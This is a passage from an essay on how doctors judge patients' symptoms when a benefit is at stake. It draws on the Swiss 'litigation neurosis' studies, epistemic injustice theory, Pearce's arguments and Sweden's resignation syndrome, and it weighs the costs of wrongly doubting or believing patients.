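Allaz and colleagues found that doctors referring patients to the Geneva pain clinic had applied the label "litigation neurosis" about as often to patients who were not seeking benefits as to those who were. This suggests that the doctors did not base their suspicions on evidence of gain. All 81 patients the researchers studied at a disability evaluation centre in Lausanne were seeking benefits, but only 15 had the label. Legal action did not explain the label either, since lawyers were supporting the claims of 40 percent of the labelled patients and 48 percent of the others.

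The labelled patients did differ from the others in similar ways at both places:

| | Geneva, labelled (22) | Geneva, others (52) | Lausanne, labelled (15) | Lausanne, others (66) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 73% | 40% | 80% | 73% |
| Of foreign origin | 59% | 23% | 80% | 61% |
| Primary schooling only | 77% | 42% | 73% | 38% |
| Major depression | 55% | 26% | 53% | 21% |
| Personality disorder | 86% | 42% | 87% | 44% |
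| Blamed an accident for the pain | 68% | 31% | 67% | 26% |

The differences in schooling, depression, personality disorder and accidents were statistically significant in both samples. The differences in sex and foreign origin were significant only in Geneva, where nearly all the labelled foreigners came from southern Europe. The researchers did not report patients' race. Their finding about men contrasts with Gould's finding that women were more likely to be misdiagnosed with hysteria. The different labels may partly explain this, since litigation neurosis suggests an accident and lost wages, while hysteria was traditionally considered a woman's disease.

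These comparisons can't show which characteristic attracted the label. A foreign labourer with little schooling is more likely to have a physically dangerous job, and therefore an accident, and the researchers did not separate these factors. The figures for personality disorder need particular caution because the label came from the referral letter, and the researchers don't say whether they kept it from the psychiatrists who made the diagnoses. A psychiatrist who has read that a patient is a litigation neurotic might be quicker to see a paranoid or dependent personality.

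Allaz and colleagues suspect that the doctors were frustrated. A depressed patient who speaks little French and keeps asking to extend his sick leave can be hard to help, and a doctor who doesn't recognize the depression may use a label that blames the patient for the difficulty. This is plausible, but the researchers didn't interview the referring doctors. The doctors might also have noticed something real about how these patients presented their pain, but "litigation neurosis" was still the wrong name for it in patients who had made no claim.

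### What disbelief does to patients

*Defining pain-validation* (Nicola, Correia and colleagues, 2022) draws on the same group's earlier analysis of 431 articles containing accounts by people with chronic pain. Common themes were that others did not believe them, lacked compassion, did not understand, or stigmatized them, and that they judged themselves harshly, including feeling guilty about burdening other people. Some patients felt that a doctor who referred them to a psychologist had decided they were "faking" or "crazy".

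The accounts are good evidence that many patients feel disbelieved and suffer because of it, but weaker evidence of what the doctors thought. A doctor may refer someone to a psychologist because psychological treatment can help with chronic pain, and the patient may still take the referral as an accusation. Nicola and colleagues suggest that the possibility of secondary gain may explain some of the scepticism, but they also describe more ordinary causes. For example, scans often show nothing, and pain that varies from day to day can look inconsistent.

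In an experiment, Shenk and Fruzzetti gave people a stressful task and responded to their feelings about it with either acceptance or dismissal. Those whose feelings were dismissed had stronger negative emotions, faster heart rates and higher skin conductance, a sign of arousal. Other research has found that social stress and negative emotions can make pain feel worse. Disbelief could therefore increase a patient's pain, but the experiment did not test that, and it involved a brief task rather than years of illness.

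The evidence about medical care is even weaker. Freeman and Centeno describe a patient whose serious injury went undiagnosed for months during a dispute over compensation, but one case can't show how often this happens. At the Geneva clinic, the labelled patients were far more likely to say that nobody had explained their pain. The label might have discouraged doctors from explaining it, or doctors might have used the label after failing to communicate with the patient. Lee and colleagues show why clinicians might undertreat children's pain, but they didn't measure whether clinicians did. They also cite studies in which professionals rated children's pain sometimes higher and sometimes lower than the children did, so clinicians don't always err towards disbelief.

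To measure the harm, researchers would have to follow patients whose doctors suspect secondary gain and compare them with equally ill patients whose doctors don't. None of these studies did so. One of the Swiss doctors thought that patients who were refused further tests would "simply run to the next" physician. Others may stop seeing doctors altogether, and they would be particularly hard to count because researchers who recruit at pain clinics, as Allaz and colleagues did, will miss them.

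## Does a benefit justify disbelief?

Doctors who dismiss a symptom because of a possible gain seldom set out their reasoning. Most of them seem to rely on an argument like this:

1. The patient benefits from the symptom.
2. People tend to report what benefits them.
3. Doctors have found no bodily cause that would explain the symptom.
4. Doctors should therefore discount the patient's report.

The argument isn't foolish. Most of us reason this way about a salesman who praises his own cars, and we are usually right to.

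### What the premises support

The warehouse worker benefits from his bad back, since he gets a monthly payment. But he would get the same payment if his pain were entirely real, because the insurance exists to pay people who are hurt.

The premise that incentives affect what people report also has good support, as people make more claims when benefits rise. But it applies equally to honest people, since someone in pain has every reason to say so when a payment depends on it. Incentives also make some people report too little. A roofer who is afraid of losing his job may tell the company doctor that his back is fine.

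The premise about bodily causes is weaker than it seems. Clarke and colleagues note that pain specialists now recognize nociplastic pain, which tissue damage can't adequately explain. In *Psychosocial factors in chronic disability*, the British neurologist Pearce (2002) notes that about 40 percent of people have significant wear in the spine on an MRI scan by the age of 40. He uses this to warn that an accident may not have caused what the scan shows. Wear this common is also weak evidence of pain, and a clean scan probably does little to rule pain out.

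The conclusion is ambiguous, because "discount" can mean giving a report less weight or treating it as false. Suppose 1,000 workers have hurt their backs, 500 are still in pain six months later, and a payment tempts some of the other 500 to say they are in pain.

| | No payment at stake | Payment at stake |
|---|---|---|
| In pain and say so | 480 of 500 | 490 of 500 |
| Not in pain but say they are | 20 of 500 | 100 of 500 |
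| Share of reports that are true | 96% | 83% |

The payment makes false reports five times as common, so an insurer is right to trust a report less when money depends on it. But a worker's report still raises the chance that he is in pain from 50 to 83 percent. Even if all 1,000 workers reported pain, a report would be uninformative, and the chance would stay at 50 percent. A report could lower the chance only if people in pain were less likely to report it than people without pain.

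An incentive matters more when other evidence already counts against the patient. If only 100 of the 1,000 workers were in pain and the reporting rates were the same, the payment would cut the share of true reports from 73 to 35 percent. An assessor who has film of a man doing what he says he can't do may reasonably consider his claim for payment as well. There is no such evidence against most patients with a secondary gain.

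Nor does the argument show that a benefit maintains the pain, which would in any case make the patient's report true.

### Motives that no answer can disprove

A patient accused of lying can try to prove his honesty, but he has no such defence if the doctor says his motive is unconscious, as Dora found when Freud took her denials as confirmation. Wechuli (2023), in *Medicalizing disabled people's emotions*, argues that doctors still reason this way although they have given up the diagnosis of hysteria. She quotes Atkins and Hodges, who observe that the more firmly a patient insists her symptoms are real, the more clinicians presume they come from her mind.

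Almost anything a patient does can be interpreted as evidence of secondary gain. Several of the interpretations in this table come from Pearce, although he mostly describes motives that he thinks patients could recognize if they chose to.

| What the patient does | How a doctor can read it as gain | An ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Protests that the symptom is real | She is resisting the truth | It is real |
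| Stays calm | The symptom has relieved an inner conflict | She has got used to it |
| Is distressed | The symptom has brought no inner relief, so the gain must be secondary (Pearce) | It hurts |
| Accepts surgery | The reward is worth an operation (Pearce) | She wants to get better |
| Questions the treatment | She is attached to her pain | The treatment isn't working |
| Improves after a settlement | She no longer needs the symptom | The dispute is over, or time has passed |
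| Stays ill after a settlement | She has gains other than money (Pearce) | She is still ill |

Any of the readings in the middle column may be right about a particular patient. But if a doctor would infer gain from either calm or distress, neither observation supports the inference. Some doctors suggest that accidents cause damage too subtle to detect, and Pearce dismisses this rival theory as "speculative and intrinsically untestable". The same criticism applies to a motive that fits every possible behaviour.

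A doctor who suspects secondary gain can keep the suspicion testable by deciding in advance what would count against it. If a worker's payments are keeping him inactive, for instance, he should become more active once the insurer guarantees them for three months regardless of what he does. If he doesn't, the doctor should become less confident in that explanation and should not look for another gain to explain his inactivity.

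Doubt can also change how patients behave. Clarke and colleagues describe "validation distress", in which people who have repeatedly felt disbelieved emphasize their suffering to have it recognized. Suppose the warehouse worker sees that his doctor is sceptical. At the next appointment he groans more and rates his pain at ten. The doctor notes the exaggeration, and the worker senses this and tries even harder to convince him. By the third visit the doctor has real evidence of exaggeration, but his own doubt caused some of it. Clarke and colleagues give no figures for how often this happens. They add that a person can both exaggerate and be truly disabled.

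Other patients react by withdrawing. *Agential Epistemic Injustice in Clinical Interactions Is Bad for Medicine* (Bortolotti, 2025) cites interviews with people who had felt unsafe or powerless while using mental health services. Some had lied to staff, and others had become passive or stopped cooperating. A clinician who already distrusted them would have found all of this suspicious.

### Epistemic injustice

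Critics of such disbelief can describe it as epistemic injustice, which the philosopher Miranda Fricker defined as "a wrong done to someone specifically in their capacity as a knower". Crichton, Carel and Kidd (2017), in *Epistemic injustice in psychiatry*, repeat her example of a white police officer who stops a black driver and asks whether the car is his. The driver truthfully says yes, but because of racial prejudice the officer doesn't believe him. Fricker calls this testimonial injustice, in which a speaker gets less credibility than he deserves because of prejudice about a group he belongs to. Doubting a known liar is not testimonial injustice, because the doubt doesn't come from such prejudice.

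Fricker also described hermeneutical injustice, in which people can't make sense of their own experience, or explain it to others, because there are no shared concepts for it. A patient with chronic fatigue syndrome, for example, may struggle to say how her exhaustion differs from depression, and her doctor may have no better words for the difference.

Kidd and Carel (2016), in *Epistemic Injustice and Illness*, argue that ill people are especially vulnerable to both kinds of epistemic injustice because of negative stereotypes and the way modern healthcare works. One such stereotype is that illness makes people too emotional or confused to report their own condition reliably.

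The doctor's reasons determine whether doubting a man because he has a pension is unjust in Fricker's sense. A doctor who gives slightly less weight to every claimant's report is responding to the claimants' incentive, but one who believes a surgeon and doubts a foreign labourer with the same claim is probably responding to who they are. The Geneva study of "litigation neurosis" gives weak grounds for suspecting that the second kind of doubt occurs.

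The theory of epistemic injustice also has weaknesses. Nielsen, Nordgaard and Henriksen (2025), in *Fundamental issues in epistemic injustice in healthcare*, could not find any study that measured how common epistemic injustice is in medicine, although philosophers often call it widespread. Later writers support the claim by citing earlier ones who had admitted that they had no data.

Nielsen and colleagues also question one of the field's best-known examples. A doctor is stitching a woman after she has given birth. She says it really hurts and asks about an anaesthetic, and he replies that she doesn't need one because he is nearly finished. Carel and Kidd took this as a failure to register her pain. But if the doctor had one stitch left, an injection would have hurt her more than the stitch. He may only have failed to explain himself, and the published case doesn't include his reasons or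 her view of what happened.

Prejudice in Fricker's sense is unintentional, so a doctor accused of it can't clear himself by finding none in his own mind. This puts him in much the same position as a patient accused of unconsciously wanting to be ill. Nielsen and colleagues warn that the charge becomes unfalsifiable if a patient's feeling of being wronged is enough to prove it. They want researchers to examine the doctor's prejudices as well as the patient's experience.

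Byrne (2020), in *Striking the balance with epistemic injustice in healthcare*, gives an example of how a charge of epistemic injustice can be mistaken. Some family doctors told researchers that they were reluctant to diagnose chronic fatigue syndrome, and one feared that the label could become a "self-fulfilling prophecy". Other philosophers had treated such remarks as signs of negative stereotyping. Byrne replies that diagnoses can change how people feel and behave, so the doctor may have been trying to protect his patients.

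Psychiatrists have objected that they can't believe everyone. They describe a depressed patient who denies a recent suicide attempt, although he has a nearly toxic level of a painkiller in his blood and marks around his neck. The best defence of the theory is Bortolotti's answer that epistemic justice has never required clinicians to believe everything they are told. She says a clinician should explore what the patient reports before challenging it, and should have a good reason for any doubt, such as the blood test and the marks in this case. She sets a higher bar for challenging people's reports of their own feelings, because people usually know their feelings better than anyone else does.

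On this view, a doctor may doubt the warehouse worker after asking what he can lift, what happens after he lifts it and how he spends his day. Learning that he has an insurer does not replace those questions.

### The case against easy belief

Pearce thinks doctors err more often in the other direction. He describes patients with lasting pain or tiredness, often after an accident, whose disability seems out of proportion to any injury. A doctor who wants to comfort such a patient may supply an impressive diagnosis. The patient then expects a chronic disease, notices every twinge and becomes more disabled. Relatives, lawyers and courts accept the illness because a doctor has vouched for it, and some of the professionals involved earn fees as long as it lasts.

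He cites a study of people with fibromyalgia, a condition of widespread pain. Those who traced it to a physical injury were much more likely to have disability compensation than those who traced very similar symptoms to an emotional trauma. If institutions reward physical explanations, patients have a reason to prefer them, whether or not they are true.

Pearce considers outright malingering uncommon, though he thinks some deliberate exaggeration is common among claimants. He also suggests that an illness that begins as exaggeration can become a way of life, until the patient believes in it. Van Egmond and Kummeling's work gives this side of the debate some support. It linked patients' hopes of a benefit, which were mostly undisclosed, to worse results in therapy. Clinicians who don't ask about such hopes because they think the question is insulting will rarely hear of them.

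Pearce could fairly reply to Bortolotti that after listening to the patient, the doctor still has to sign a certificate or refuse to, and that signing out of kindness can do harm.

His own diagnosis, that these patients want the sick role for its secondary gains, is much less convincing. He reaches it largely by elimination, rejecting undetectable damage because nobody can test for it and conversion disorder because the patients are distressed and stay ill for a long time. But finding fault with two explanations doesn't establish a third, and he has no direct evidence of what the patients wanted. He is also sure that grimacing and grunting during an examination are deliberate, although researchers have found no reliable link between such behaviour and deception.

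His point about labels holds despite these objections. If a frightening diagnosis makes people worse, doctors should explain symptoms more carefully and promise recovery where they honestly can, and they can do both without disbelieving patients.

### Resignation syndrome in Sweden

Swedish doctors faced an extreme version of this problem. From 1998, children in families seeking asylum stopped speaking, moving and eating. Some lay unresponsive for months or years while their families and nurses fed them through a tube. The alleged gain was a residence permit, which would benefit the parents as well as the child.

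*Looking back at resignation syndrome* (Sallin, 2025) is the main source for this history. The first known patient was a 17-year-old boy of Chechen descent who became apathetic after Sweden refused his family residency. He recovered nine months later, after the authorities reversed the decision. Estimates put the number of children affected before 2014 at more than 1,000, and the national patient register lists another 432 from 2014 to 2021.

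Most of the doctors involved blamed trauma and the fear of deportation. A 2013 national guideline reported that experienced therapists considered permanent residency by far the most effective "treatment". Some evidence supported the role of trauma. *Asylum-seeking children with resignation syndrome* (Von Knorring and Hultcrantz, 2019) described 46 affected children, 38 of whom had received a refusal. According to a later review, *The neurobiology of functional neurological disorders characterised by impaired awareness*, all 46 had experienced or witnessed violence, or threats against a close relative. Almost all had had depression or post-traumatic stress disorder before they became unresponsive.

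But trauma could not explain why the illness was almost confined to Sweden, when refugee children elsewhere had had similar experiences. It mostly affected children of families from the former Soviet Union and the former Yugoslavia, and did not affect those who had arrived without their parents. Critics suspected that some parents were drugging their children or telling them to pretend. A working group of Swedish paediatricians answered that there was a "consensus" that manipulation and poisoning could be dismissed.

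The official findings were less settled than that. Sallin says one government report listed manipulation among many possible factors. The National Board of Health and Welfare also told doctors in a memorandum to consider it, after six children improved away from their families. The paediatricians' group protested, the Board withdrew the memorandum, and the 2013 guideline did not mention manipulation. SBU, the Swedish agency that assesses medical evidence, searched the literature for *Resignation syndrome* in November 2019 and found no relevant study of how reliable the diagnosis was or whether any treatment worked.

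In the same year, former patients said publicly that their parents had forced them to simulate the illness. One boy, Nermin, had spent twelve months in a small bedroom while his parents tried to make him lose weight. He had thought about killing himself. He was convinced the nurses and doctors knew he wasn't really ill.

Sallin counts roughly 40 reported cases of feigning, some coerced. In each, a victim or perpetrator said it had happened, or the circumstances allowed no other explanation. These make up about 3 percent of all recorded and estimated cases. The true share could be much higher, because researchers who had ruled out manipulation did not look for it. But nobody has shown that most of the children were pretending, and Sallin thinks others had real, involuntary symptoms.

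*Separation and not residency permit restores function in resignation syndrome* (Sallin, Evers and colleagues, 2021) examined the records of 13 children who had stayed at Solsidan, a residential home. Its staff eventually began separating children from their parents during treatment and keeping the asylum case out of the treatment. Two children did not know that their families had received temporary permits, so the researchers counted them as having no permit.

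| | Child separated from parents | Child not separated |
|---|---|---|
| No permit that the child knew of | 7 of 7 recovered | 1 of 1 recovered |
| Family received a permit | 1 of 1 recovered | 0 of 4 recovered |

These results are strong evidence against the belief that a permit was necessary for recovery. They can't show whether separation cured the children, because four of the five who stayed with their parents also received a permit. The researchers acknowledge this, and they made the comparison only after seeing the data.

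Separation would help a child whose parents had ordered him to lie still, but it might equally help one who had become involuntarily ill in a frightened, despairing family. The records described three of the 13 as feigning. A staff member had surprised one of them running across the floor, which is strong evidence. In another case, the evidence was mainly that staff found the parents' story incredible, which is much weaker. All three recovered, including two who had arrived with feeding tubes.

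Changes in the law provide evidence about the incentive. In 2016 Sweden replaced permanent permits with temporary ones and stopped treating the syndrome as a special ground for staying. New cases fell from 62 in 2017 to six in 2021, a drop of 90 percent. The number of asylum seekers aged 6 to 17 from the usual countries fell by only 54 percent between 2017 and 2022. Temporary permits can hardly have made families less afraid of deportation, so fear alone doesn't explain the decline. Doctors may also have become less willing to make the diagnosis, especially after the revelations of 2019. Sallin, who has long argued that Swedish policy helped to create the illness, thinks the official account of the illness gave some families a reason to feign symptoms and led other children to develop real ones.

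This history largely bears out Pearce's warning. Uppsala University's *What we can learn from the resignation syndrome endemic in Sweden* (2026) describes a paper suggesting that the strong commitment to protecting the children affected their care and even helped shape the condition. Göran Bodegård, a doctor and once the children's best-known advocate, later agreed that manipulation could explain why there were so many cases.

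But the former patients also make Fricker's complaint. "No one asks us how we're doing," one of them said. "Everyone talks to us through our parents." The doctors had believed the parents and left them in charge of the child's care. A doctor who reacted to the permit by calling Nermin a cheat would also have failed him, because he had not chosen to pretend. He needed somebody to doubt his illness but take his distress seriously, preferably without his parents present.

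### The cost of each mistake

A patient whose doctor wrongly doubts him can lose treatment, income and the will to ask for help again. Bortolotti describes a student, Robert, who told an emergency practitioner that he felt miserable and suicidal. The practitioner pointed out that he sometimes smiled and had plans for the evening, and sent him away with the address of a self-help website and advice to continue with his university counselling. In the next three months Robert returned twice, once after an overdose. Bortolotti accepts that a better conversation might not have prevented this. Robert said he would not have gone back if the university's counselling service hadn't told him to.

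Wrongly believing a patient costs insurers and taxpayers money and can hurt the patient. The man with the fishing rod went through procedures he probably didn't need, and Nermin lost a year of his childhood. Exposed frauds also make life harder for later honest claimants.

The better choice depends on how harmful each mistake would be as well as how likely it is. If refusing an honest worker did four times as much harm as paying a dishonest one, an insurer would do less harm by paying whenever the chance that the worker is honest exceeds 20 percent. If the two mistakes were equally harmful, the threshold would be 50 percent. Nobody can measure the harms this precisely, and insurers and patients will disagree about them. But a doctor who seriously doubts a patient can still be right to help him.

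The threshold also depends on the decision. A course of exercises does little harm to someone who doesn't need it, so a doctor can offer one on the patient's word. Surgeons should want much better evidence before implanting a device in someone's spine, however honest the patient is. A doctor therefore doesn't need to reach a single verdict on whether to believe the warehouse worker.

### Talking about the benefit

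Nicola and colleagues argue that clinicians can validate a patient's pain whatever they decide about medication, fitness for work or an insurance claim. By this they mean believing that the pain is real to the patient, seeing it as an understandable human experience, and telling the patient so. A doctor can do this and still refuse to prescribe an opioid. Validation is harder for a doctor who suspects deceit, since he can't honestly say he believes the pain is real. But he can admit that he is uncertain, ask for the patient's own view and say what he would need to find out.

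The doctor can also ask about the benefit directly. Suppose he asks the warehouse worker what would happen to the payments if the worker tried lighter work for a month. The worker says he would lose them at once and might wait half a year for them to restart if his back gave out. Trying to work would then be a serious risk even for a man who badly wants to return. Without accusing him of anything, the doctor can ask the insurer to keep the claim open during a trial period. That would help if the payments are influencing what the worker does, and it would do little harm if they aren't.

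The staff at Solsidan did something similar when they told parents that nobody would discuss the asylum case with the child. They assumed the child was physically healthy and reacting to an unbearable situation. They spoke to him as if he were fully awake, brought him to the dinner table and included him in board games. They did not make him confess before he could recover. Separating a child from his parents is a far more drastic step, which in Sweden may require a court order, but any doctor can try to see a patient alone.

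Clarke and colleagues advise assessors writing a report for a court or insurer to describe any inconsistencies and leave the question of intent to the court. The next reader would learn much more about the warehouse worker if, instead of "secondary gain", the doctor wrote: "Receives a monthly payment and fears losing it if he attempts work. Reports pain on lifting. Lifted a ten-kilogram box twice today, then stopped and said his back hurt."
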